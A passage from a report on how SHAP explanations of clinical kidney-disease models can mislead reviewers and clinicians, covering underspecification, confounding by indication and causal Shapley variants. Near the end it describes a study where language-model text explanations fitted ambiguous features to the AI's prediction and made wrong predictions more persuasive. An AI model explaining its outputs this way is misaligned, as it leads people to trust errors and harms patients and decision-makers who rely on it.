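Elshewey and colleagues justify specific gravity and albumin by calling them integral to the diagnosis and staging of CKD. This is right for albumin, but KDIGO's grades don't use specific gravity. They also write that high creatinine was a significant predictor and explain this by its role in measuring kidney function, but creatinine is not among the 17 inputs they list for their model. Either the analysis came from a different version of the model, or they explained the influence of an input the model never had, and the explanation sounds equally convincing in both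 cases.

Leaving out inputs that are harder to explain has a similar effect. *Interpretable machine learning model based on routine metabolic laboratory indices* describes a model that identifies advanced CKD in a different group of patients. It calls the SHAP patterns clinically coherent, citing the effects of urea, phosphorus and uric acid. But in its ranking of the inputs, the patient's place of residence came third, ahead of albumin. Residence might reflect real differences in health, or only which patients the hospital received from which areas. That uncertainty is a good reason to worry about the model, even if the patterns for urea make sense.

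*Temporal Fusion Nexus* counted the low importance of sex and blood group as agreement with the specialist, who also considered them less relevant. But when a t-SNE map of the network's hidden features showed separate groups by sex and blood group, the paper took this as a sign that the network had learned clinically relevant patterns. Both findings can be true, but they can't both confirm the same medical knowledge.

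Developers can also choose their explanation method, which makes approval even easier to get. Suppose that with any one method, a flawed model has a 50% chance of producing a convincing chart and a sound model has a 95% chance. Approval would then raise confidence that the model is sound from 70% to 82%. If developers try three methods with independent results and publish the most convincing chart, a flawed model's chance rises to 87.5%, and approval raises confidence only to 73%. Developers may do this without intending to mislead anyone, because they believe that a method that produced a strange chart was faulty.

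Some researchers are more careful. *An explainable machine learning framework for cross-dataset chronic kidney disease risk prediction* warns that its explanations are not evidence of causality, external validity or clinical validity. It also reports the seemingly odd result that scrambling the test patients' creatinine values slightly improved the model's score, possibly because the model also had their GFR.

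### Equally good models that work differently

Models can agree with medical knowledge to the same extent, predict equally well and still differ in ways that matter to patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested this with networks that predict whether a patient will develop AKI within 48 hours, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 networks, five of each of three recurrent types. Networks of the same type differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. On ordinary test data, all 15 performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well a model finds rare events.

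Staff usually measured creatinine in the morning, along with a broad set of routine tests. Patients who needed closer monitoring often had extra measurements at other times, with a smaller set of tests. A network can use these habits as a sign of risk, just as the hypothetical ward model used the number of creatinine tests. To measure this, the researchers then shifted all the test records by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also removed all blood tests outside a basic set of seven, which includes creatinine.

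Performance fell, and the scores of the 15 networks spread further apart. One network was far more sensitive to the changes than another of the same type, trained on the same data with a different seed. Most of the decisions that flipped in the two networks were for different patients or at different times. The alterations were imperfect because kidney function varies a little over the day and the removed tests contained some medical information, but that can't explain why two networks with the same design reacted so differently.

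A SHAP chart of laboratory values would probably put creatinine near the top for all 15 networks, because doctors diagnose AKI from it. Nephrologists would then approve all 15, including those that depend most on the hospital's routine. The researchers also found that a network trained without the time of day performed just as well on ordinary test data. This shortcut was therefore unnecessary, and how much each network relied on it depended largely on chance during training.

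*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where retraining a model with a new random seed can noticeably change its scores.

One response is to look for inputs that several models rank highly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, trained eight kinds of model to predict AKI from data recorded in the 24 hours before admission to a Chinese hospital. Correlations between the models' importance rankings ran from 0.42 to 0.92. Seven inputs ranked in the top ten for at least four models, and the researchers counted these as consensus predictors.

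The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, so some of the disagreement may come from the weaker ones, and the low correlations don't prove that equally good models disagree. The vote makes the list less dependent on any one algorithm. But all eight models learned from the same hospital's records, so a feature that reflects a shortcut in those records could easily get enough votes to make the list.

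### When accepted knowledge is wrong or incomplete

So far, this report has treated the experts' beliefs as the correct answer, but in kidney medicine an accepted answer recently changed. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation gave Black patients an eGFR about 16% higher than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Its developers had found that Black participants had higher creatinine on average at the same measured filtration rate, and doctors commonly attributed this to greater muscle mass. The 2021 version dropped the race term.

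The race term affected treatment because patients in the United States can start collecting waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose eGFR was 18 before the adjustment would have had a reported eGFR of about 21, and so could not yet have started collecting waiting time.

Suppose a model built in 2019 estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same creatinine. A SHAP chart of this effect would have agreed with the standard equation at the time, and a reviewer might have praised it. Three years later, another reviewer could have cited the same chart as a sign of bias, though the model had not changed. For a model that ignored race, the two judgments would have been reversed. If hospital records contain eGFR values from the old equation, a model trained on them also learns the race adjustment even when race is not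 an input, and the effect will appear under "eGFR" in its SHAP chart.

In other cases the accepted rule is correct for most patients but not for all. Among patients on dialysis, low creatinine is associated with a higher risk of death, although many people would expect high creatinine to raise any predicted risk because it usually means poor kidney function. These patients' kidneys remove little creatinine, so the level before a dialysis session depends largely on how much muscle they have and how well they eat, and frail, undernourished patients tend to have low levels. Low creatinine should therefore often have a positive SHAP value in an accurate model of death on dialysis. Most nephrologists know this, but a reviewer using a simple checklist would mark it as an error.

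Low creatinine may matter outside dialysis too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, patients who went on to develop AKI had a lower median creatinine at admission than the others (69 vs. 80 µmol/l) and a higher median eGFR (98 vs. 82). Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that the AKI group was in worse condition at admission, as reflected in significant differences in laboratory results. These patients may well have been sicker, since 17% of them died in hospital compared with 1.5% of the others. But their median creatinine looked better, perhaps because some of them had little muscle, or because a patient who starts at a low level needs a smaller rise to reach 1.5 times the baseline. The values were also more spread out in the AKI group, so risk may have been high at both ends of the range. A bar chart with creatinine and eGFR near the top would look as expected but show none of these patterns.

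Experts with mistaken expectations can reject sound models more often than flawed ones. Suppose that experts approved only 60% of sound models, because the rest had learned something true that the experts didn't believe, but approved 80% of flawed ones. Their approval would lower confidence that a model is sound from 70% to 64%.

### A fairer test

Researchers could measure the two approval rates instead of guessing them. First, several nephrologists would write down their expectations before seeing any results. For each input, they would record the direction they expect, a rough rank, and the kinds of patient for whom the direction should reverse. They would also list the results that would make them reject the model. They should work separately so that the researchers can measure how far they agree.

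The developers would then build flawed versions of the model on purpose. One version might rely on the number of blood tests, another on default values for missing results, and another on a code that staff entered after the outcome. Others could have a reversed effect in one small group of patients, like the asthma rule. Each flawed version should have about the same AUROC on ordinary test data as the sound versions. Otherwise the test would only show that experts can recognise models already known to perform badly.

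As with any planted shortcut, the developers would have to confirm that each flawed version uses its flaw. They should choose the explanation method, its settings and the background data in advance, and use the same ones for every version. The nephrologists would see the charts in random order, without knowing which models were flawed, and would judge them by the criteria they had written down.

Suppose the nephrologists approved 38 of 40 sound versions and 12 of 40 flawed ones. The approval rate for flawed models would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. If a new model had a 70% chance of being sound before review, approval would raise that chance to about 88%, or between 83% and 92% given the uncertainty in the 30% rate. At two minutes a chart, each nephrologist would need less than three hours to review all 80.

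Researchers should report the results separately for each kind of flaw. Nephrologists might catch every reversed effect and miss every default value, and the average of 30% would then describe neither. The test would also provide little evidence about flaws that nobody thought to include, and flaws that developers build on purpose may be easier to see than accidental ones. Researchers could partly correct for these limits by adding real models that passed review and later failed at another hospital.

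## Why a SHAP value is not the effect of a treatment

Nephrologists who rightly approve a model could still make mistakes if they used its SHAP chart to choose a treatment. A doctor deciding on a drug needs to know how much it would change the patient's outcome, and a model can predict very well without containing that information.

### Changing the record and changing the patient

If someone changes the creatinine value entered for a patient in a kidney model from 3.0 to 1.0 mg/dl, the predicted risk falls, but the patient's kidneys are no better. Interventional SHAP makes changes of this kind. The word "interventional" refers to setting the model's inputs, not to treating the patient.

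Statisticians write $P(Y\mid T)$ for the risk of outcome $Y$ among patients who received treatment $T$, and use the *do* operator, $P(Y\mid do(T))$, for the risk if doctors gave $T$ to everyone. A model trained on hospital records estimates the first risk, which can differ from the second because doctors had reasons for choosing which patients to treat.

SHAP's own documentation warns that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". In the article containing that warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every input. In the simulation, sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed to have little need for the product. Large discounts therefore got negative SHAP values, although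 a discount made any given customer slightly more likely to renew. A company that cut its discounts because of those values would have lost customers.

### Furosemide in sepsis

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew this kind of advice from SHAP values in *Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Persistent Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*. They used boosted trees to predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis would have AKI lasting more than 48 hours. They built the model from the records of 17,928 patients at a Boston hospital, using 12 inputs from the first day. Its AUROC was 0.87 on held-back patients and between 0.85 and 0.98 in four other cohorts.

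One input was the dose of furosemide, a diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys produce more urine). Furosemide on the day of admission had positive SHAP values. Jiang and colleagues write that this "calls into question the conventional wisdom" about diuretics in AKI, and that doctors should be more cautious about prescribing them.

But their own figures show that the patients with persistent AKI were sicker from the start:

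| First day in intensive care | Persistent AKI | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median urine output | 1,345 ml | 1,910 ml |
| Median organ failure score (SOFA) | 6 | 4 |
| On a ventilator | 65.1% | 45.6% |
| Chronic heart failure | 32.8% | 20.5% |
| Given any diuretic | 37.8% | 26.0% |

Doctors give furosemide to patients who pass little urine or retain too much fluid, and these patients' AKI is more likely to last regardless of treatment. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, so the treatment looks worse than it is. The asthma rule was misleading in the opposite direction, because good care made a dangerous illness look safe.

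The comparison group adds to the problem because 55% of the patients without persistent AKI had no AKI on the first day. Much of the difference between the groups therefore has nothing to do with how well patients recover from AKI.

Dialysis on the first day also had positive SHAP values. The study counted anyone who started dialysis within 48 hours of developing AKI as having persistent AKI, so the definition of the outcome partly explains these values. If positive SHAP values were a reason for caution about furosemide, they would also be a reason for caution about dialysis, which Jiang and colleagues do not suggest.

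### One hundred patients

The distortion can be large. For example, a hypothetical drug lowers the risk of lasting kidney injury by 10 percentage points in both severe and mild cases, but doctors give it mostly to patients with severe cases.

| | Given the drug | Their risk | Not given the drug | Their risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 | 50% | 8 | 60% |
| Mild | 6 | 5% | 54 | 15% |
| All | 38 | 43% | 62 | 21% |

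Treated patients have twice the risk of untreated ones because 32 of the 38 are severe cases. To find the real effect, one has to give both treatments the same mix of patients:

$$P(Y\mid do(T))=\sum_s P(Y\mid T,s)\,P(s)$$

Here $s$ is severity. If everyone got the drug, the risk would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. If nobody did, it would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%.

A model whose only input is whether a patient received a drug predicts a risk of 42.9% for a treated patient. The average prediction is 29.2%, so the drug's SHAP value is +13.7 percentage points. The model is perfectly calibrated and the SHAP value is correct, but a doctor who read that value as the drug's effect would think the drug harmful and withhold a treatment that works.

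Adding severity as a second input lets the model learn all four risks. For a severe patient who got the drug, interventional SHAP then gives the drug −6.2 points. This is smaller than the true effect because SHAP compares her with a reference group in which 38% of patients also got the drug. Conditional SHAP gives it +5.8 points because getting the drug suggests that a patient is a severe case. The two values have opposite signs even though they come from the same model, which has learned the drug's effect exactly.

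Real records don't capture severity in a single column. The furosemide model had the organ failure score, AKI stage and urine output, which correct for part of the difference in severity between patients. But if a doctor gives furosemide because a patient's lungs sound wet, and no field the model uses records that, furosemide's SHAP value can reflect the rest of the difference.

### Holding the wrong things constant

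Adding more inputs can also make the problem worse. The furosemide model used urine output from the same 24 hours in which the drug was given, and furosemide increases urine output. Suppose two patients both passed 1,500 ml, one with furosemide and one without. The patient who needed the drug to pass that much probably has worse kidneys, so an accurate model should predict a higher risk for her. Furosemide could therefore get a positive SHAP value even if it were harmless. Using only urine output from before the first dose would avoid this.

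Inputs that are consequences of the disease cause similar trouble. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a blood sugar test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast first. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

$G$ is the blood sugar, $C$ is the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise. With the noise and the 15% diabetes rate that Martin and Haufe assume, a blood sugar reading of 125 means a 96% chance of diabetes if $C$ is 20, but only 3% if $C$ is 60, because breakfast then explains most of the reading. A big breakfast therefore gets a negative SHAP value, even though eating one does not prevent diabetes. In a second simulation, a high body mass index, which raises the risk of diabetes, also got negative values once the model included two measures of blood sugar.

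Creatinine could do the same in a model that detects kidney disease, since both poor filtration and large muscles raise it. At a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dl, a muscular man is less likely to have kidney disease than a frail one. High muscle mass would therefore get a negative SHAP value, but that would not be evidence that lifting weights protects the kidneys.

### Who enters the data and who gets tested

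The way patients are selected for a dataset can also make a treatment look better or worse than it is. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* compares two fluids for treating sepsis: albumin, which is expensive, and crystalloids, which are cheap salt solutions. Hospitals are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when the treatment is expensive. If researchers use that code to find patients, they get albumin patients with a wide range of severity but only the sickest crystalloid patients, which makes albumin look better than it is.

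Requiring a minimum number of laboratory results has a similar effect. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia and found that those with a life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. Suppose a kidney study includes only people with at least three creatinine results. Patients on a heart drug that requires regular blood tests will qualify even if their kidneys are healthy, while most others will qualify because a doctor was worried about their kidneys. The heart drug would then seem to protect the kidneys.

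Medical records can show that a doctor was worried without showing why. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how the process of care affects the predictive value of 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. As with the creatinine tests in the veterans' records, a test outside the morning routine often means that someone was concerned. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when a test is ordered predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock but which turned out to come at least partly from more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

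Worry about a patient can lead a doctor both to order a creatinine test at 3 a.m. and to prescribe furosemide. Researchers estimating the drug's effect could therefore use the timing of earlier tests as a rough measure of the doctor's concern, although it can't capture everything the doctor noticed.

### Protective factors and target values

Several recent papers come close to giving medical advice based on SHAP plots. *Oxidative balance score predicts chronic kidney disease risk in overweight adults* reports negative SHAP values for exercise, magnesium and vitamin B6, and suggests that they may be protective. They may be, but kidney disease could also reduce how much people exercise and how much magnesium they eat. People with the disease often feel too tired to exercise, and doctors may tell them to avoid potassium-rich foods, many of which also contain magnesium.

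*Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of dialysis risk in CKD, calls a high eGFR and a high haematocrit (packed cell volume) protective. Failing kidneys make less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so a low haematocrit is partly a sign of the disease. A blood transfusion would raise the haematocrit and lower the predicted risk without repairing the kidneys.

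Other papers report thresholds. *Machine-learning prediction of 30-day infection-related hospitalization in advanced CKD* identifies "clinically meaningful thresholds" at which the predicted risk starts to rise, including a blood albumin of 3.8 g/dl and a sodium of 138 mmol/l. The furosemide study reports that a urine output below 1,380 ml a day, a body mass index above 24.92 and an age above 66 push predictions towards persistent AKI.

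*Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* defines its thresholds as the points where the SHAP value crosses zero, and treats them as points beyond which an input has a different or stronger effect. But a SHAP value of zero only means that the input neither raises nor lowers the prediction on average. In the earlier example of a risk score that rises steadily as eGFR falls, the "threshold" would be 90 or 40 depending on the reference patients, although the slope of the score doesn't change at either value.

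Even if the risk curve really bends at 1,380 ml of urine a day, that volume is not a treatment target. A doctor could probably get some patients above it with furosemide. *Effects of low-dose furosemide combined with aminophylline on the renal function* reports a randomised trial in septic shock in which the two drugs raised urine output but made no difference to creatinine. Fewer of the treated patients died, so the combination may have helped in another way, but the trial showed no sign that the extra urine reflected better filtration.

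Thresholds are easier to defend for choosing whom to examine. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* proposes screening as one use for them. Screening people with a body mass index above 30 makes sense if they are at higher risk, whether or not their weight is the cause.

Some kidney papers are more careful. KFDeep's developers warn against causal readings of their results. *Interpretable Multiple-Instance Learning of Glomerular Pathomics and Subtype Ratios for eGFR Classification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that its SHAP values do not exactly break down even the network's own decision. This is because the network combines measurements of hundreds of the kidney's tiny filters, while the team applied SHAP to a weighted average of those measurements.

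### What causal and asymmetric Shapley values add

Some researchers have tried to build knowledge of causes into the attributions themselves. *Causal Shapley Values* changes how SHAP fills in unknown inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The unknown inputs take the values they would have if someone had set the known inputs. In the example of 100 patients, making a case severe changes the chance of getting the drug to 80%, but giving the drug doesn't change how severe the case was. The method can also separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs.

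*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) changes the averaging instead. It usually keeps only the orders in which causes become known before their effects, so severity always comes before the drug.

Both methods need a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a severe patient who got the drug, the model that uses both inputs gives these attributions, in percentage points:

| Version | Severity | Drug |
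|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +27.0 | −6.2 |
| Conditional | +15.0 | +5.8 |
| Causal, severity affects treatment | +24.9 | −4.1 |
| Asymmetric, severity first | +22.8 | −2.0 |
| Causal, arrow reversed | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| Asymmetric, drug first | +7.1 | +13.7 |

The values in each row add up to 20.8 percentage points, the difference between her risk of 50% and the average. With the right diagram, both methods show the drug lowering the predicted risk. If someone draws the arrow backwards, both show the drug raising it, and the output contains no sign of the mistake.

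Asymmetric values can also change when the user adds an arrow that has no effect. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 0.25. If the user declares that the first input comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, although the data are the same.

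The *shapr* software (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user only has to put groups of inputs in causal order and, for causal Shapley values, say which groups have hidden common causes. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) identifies cases where exact asymmetric values are fast to compute even though ordinary SHAP values are not. Getting the causal diagram right is the difficult part. A single arrow would not be enough for the furosemide model, because low urine output leads doctors to give furosemide, which then raises urine output within the same day.

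A correct causal diagram does not compensate for an input missing from the model. If treatment is the model's only input, the drug's causal Shapley value is still +13.7, because the method describes how the prediction changes with the drug, and this model predicts a higher risk for anyone who gets it.

Martin and Haufe show that causal Shapley values also fail on the breakfast example, giving carbohydrates a negative value. Their own method, cc-Shapley, gives the correct value of zero. But they developed it to remove false associations that come from holding consequences constant, not to estimate treatment effects. In the example of 100 patients, it would still give the drug +5.8 points, because it is designed to keep the ordinary association between the drug and the outcome.

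### What a trial or an emulated trial adds

A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so severity does not affect who gets it. In the invented example, both groups would contain about 40% severe cases, and their risks would be about 23% and 33%. Around 310 patients per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would not need to know what doctors look for when they prescribe the drug, or even to measure severity.

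Such trials exist for diuretics. Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of diuretics* (2025) pooled 64 randomised or nearly randomised studies with 9,871 participants. Among people who already had AKI, diuretics made little or no difference to the need for dialysis (risk ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.04) or to deaths (1.08, 0.96 to 1.22), and probably increased irregular heartbeats. When doctors used them to prevent AKI, they may have lowered the risk by about a quarter, but the evidence for this has low certainty.

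So there are good reasons to be cautious about diuretics in established AKI, and Jiang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of trials that found no significant benefit. But the trials do not show that diuretics make AKI last longer, although a doctor might take the positive SHAP values to mean that they do.

Researchers who can't run a trial often compare similar patients in existing records. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Association between furosemide administration and outcomes in critically ill patients*, using AKI patients from the same Boston hospital as the furosemide model. They matched 4,427 patients who got furosemide with 4,427 who had similar measured characteristics but got no diuretic. In the furosemide group, 67.6% recovered kidney function and 14.3% died in hospital, compared with 59.2% and 22.0% in the other group.

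The matched comparison makes furosemide look very beneficial, while the SHAP values made it look harmful and the trials found little difference. The matched result is probably too favourable, because matching can balance only what the records contain, and doctors may have withheld furosemide from patients who seemed too unstable for it. Zhao and colleagues ask for randomised trials to check their findings.

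An emulated trial is a stricter way to use records. Researchers first write down the trial they would have liked to run and then copy it as closely as the data allow. For furosemide, they could:

1. include adults with sepsis who have just developed AKI and have not yet had a diuretic;
2. start the clock for everyone at the diagnosis of AKI;
3. compare furosemide within the next six hours with no diuretic in that time;
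4. adjust for severity, fluid overload, heart failure and urine output, all measured before the clock starts;
5. count deaths, dialysis and kidney recovery over a fixed period, such as 30 days.

Starting follow-up at the same point prevents a common error called immortal time bias. If follow-up starts at admission but some patients get the drug only on day three, those patients must have survived until then, which makes the drug look more beneficial than it is. Patients who die within the first six hours, before anyone could give them furosemide, need special handling for the same reason.

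*The early bird in renal rescue* (She, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied trial emulation to the timing of dialysis and similar treatments in AKI. Machine learning can also help adjust for confounders. Dillon and colleagues describe a method that predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the confounders, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two are related. In their simulation, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals, although SHAP had ranked advertising among the top inputs.

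These methods still depend on having measured the reasons for treatment. Researchers can check for missing reasons by using patient records to emulate a completed trial. If the emulation finds a large benefit where the real trial found none, they have good reason to suspect that the doctors knew something the records don't contain.

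## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A doctor who knows that SHAP values are not treatment effects can still be misled by them, for example by accepting a wrong prediction because the SHAP chart looks sensible. Researchers study this by giving people the same cases with and without explanations. The most detailed experiments come from intensive care, general hospital medicine, dermatology and radiology, so applying them to nephrologists and kidney models takes some guesswork.

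### Liking, trusting, following and deciding better

Suppose a model gives a hospital patient a high risk of AKI, and the SHAP chart puts creatinine at the top. The nephrologist may like the chart, trust the model more because of it, and follow the warning by stopping a drug that can harm the kidneys. If the warning was a false alarm and the patient needed the drug, all three reactions were harmful. An explanation benefits patients only if it leads to better decisions, but studies often count it as a benefit when clinicians like the explanation, trust the model or follow its advice.

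Doctors should therefore trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In this invented example, doctors make a yes/no decision about each of 100 patients, so a doctor who rejects a wrong prediction decides correctly.

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions if the model is right for 80 patients | Correct decisions if it is right for 60 |
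|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 40% | 72 | 69 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 80% | 76 | 62 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 20% | 88 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors follow the model's predictions more often, whether they are right or wrong. This improves decisions at the hospital where the model is usually right, so a trial there would appear successful, but it does harm at the other hospital. The informative explanation helps at both because it also helps doctors notice the model's mistakes.

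To tell whether explanations improve clinicians' judgment or only make them follow the advice more often, an experiment must include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper, so anyone who followed the advice more often would have scored higher.

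Kidney models are harder to test this way because most give a probability. If a patient with a predicted risk of 12% develops AKI, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Researchers would have to choose cases where they know the model's predicted risks are far too high or too low for similar patients.

### What a score of 4.5 out of 5 leaves open

Many studies only ask clinicians what they think of an explanation. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors three patient cases with explanations from heart disease models, and asked them to rate the usefulness of each type of explanation from 1 to 5. SHAP charts of global importance scored 4.5. Counterfactual statements, which describe how the prediction would change if an input changed, scored 4.2. LIME, which fits a simple model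 around a single prediction, scored 3.1.

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the SHAP score has a rough 95% interval of 4.1 to 4.9, so the high rating is probably not due to chance in a small sample. But the study didn't measure doctors' decisions. A doctor could give the chart a 5 after misreading it, or give the same score to a chart from a badly flawed model. A chart of global importance is also the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to tell when the prediction for one of them is wrong.

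One doctor liked the counterfactual statements because "I can tell the patient what to change". One example in the study was that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dl would reduce the risk by 15%. That figure is how much the model's predicted risk falls when the cholesterol value in the record is edited, not the effect of treating the patient, so a high satisfaction score here may partly reflect a misunderstanding.

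*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians gave its SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions, but warns against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit.

Clinicians' ratings of explanations may also reflect plausibility. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, found that acceptance depended partly on whether the output agreed with existing clinical knowledge. It also found that decimals and negative values confused staff, and SHAP values usually include both. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that cardiovascular professionals preferred SHAP to two alternatives, and attributes this preference to SHAP's familiar bar charts, which are quick to read under time pressure. High ratings for SHAP may therefore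 partly reflect how it is displayed.

In some fields, few studies go beyond ratings of explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in clinics. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and only two showed them to clinical users. None tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

### Doctors follow the advice with or without an explanation

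Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured both opinions and behaviour. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked under four conditions with different patients:

- the patient's data alone;
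- the data and the doses that other doctors had given similar patients;
- the data and an AI system's recommended doses;
- the data, the recommended doses and a list of the five most important inputs.

The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose with the data alone, and by 85 ml an hour when an explanation was added. The explanation also made little difference to the shift in the vasopressor dose. The doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations.

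The experiment can't show whether the doctors made better decisions, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. The AI system uses k-means to sort patients into 750 clusters and recommends doses for each cluster. Its explanation listed the inputs on which a patient was closest to the cluster's average. This explanation was weak because it helped explain why the patient was in that cluster but not why the system recommended that dose. Several doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. A chart with creatinine and urine output at the top might have influenced them more.

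AI advice alone can strongly affect clinicians' decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestions, some of which were unsafe.

Explanations have a clearer effect on trust. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) report that explanations generally increased 24 intensive-care clinicians' confidence in an AI system for sepsis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports the same for dermatologists, who also became more confident in their own diagnoses. But the persuasive explanation in the invented example would also raise average trust.

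Adding an explanation to a model's prediction may hardly change clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the image areas that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could come from practice or another look at the scan, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

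### Can a plausible explanation make a wrong prediction more convincing?

A doctor who doubts a prediction wants to know what it is based on, and a list of accepted risk factors can remove that doubt without making the prediction any more accurate. SHAP can easily have this effect unintentionally. Its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, so it explains a false alarm as completely as a correct warning.

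The best-known experiment, a JAMA trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues described in The Hospitalist, tested whether implausible explanations would help clinicians notice a bad model. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first assessed two cases without AI, then six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw explanations that marked the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

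Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations showed the biased model relying on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions, but "this was surprisingly not the case". The explanations reduced the harm by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from 3 points worse to 7 points better.

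This is strong evidence against relying on explanations to protect doctors from a bad model. It doesn't show that explanations make wrong predictions more persuasive, since accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with them. The study was an online survey, and the X-ray maps it used differ from SHAP charts. A nephrologist might find it easier to object to "bed number" at the top of a list than to a coloured patch near the edge of an X-ray, but developers should test whether nephrologists would object before counting on it as a safeguard.

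Doctors sometimes resist bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases and advice from an AI system that they knew to be weaker in complex cases. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, though always following the AI would have been optimal in only 31.8%. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, which left them more room to reason for themselves, did worse, at 42.9%.

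The clearest evidence for the persuasion effect comes from people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 of them to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

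| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Map of influential image areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as expected if explanations mainly make people follow the advice more often. The text explanation had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the text explanation would do worse than the prediction alone once accuracy fell below about 58%.

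The text interpreted ambiguous criteria to fit the AI's prediction more often than it described features that were not in the photograph, which it rarely did. When the AI misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, for instance, the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A SHAP chart can similarly make a small rise in creatinine seem to support whatever the model predicted.

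### Are doctors better protected?

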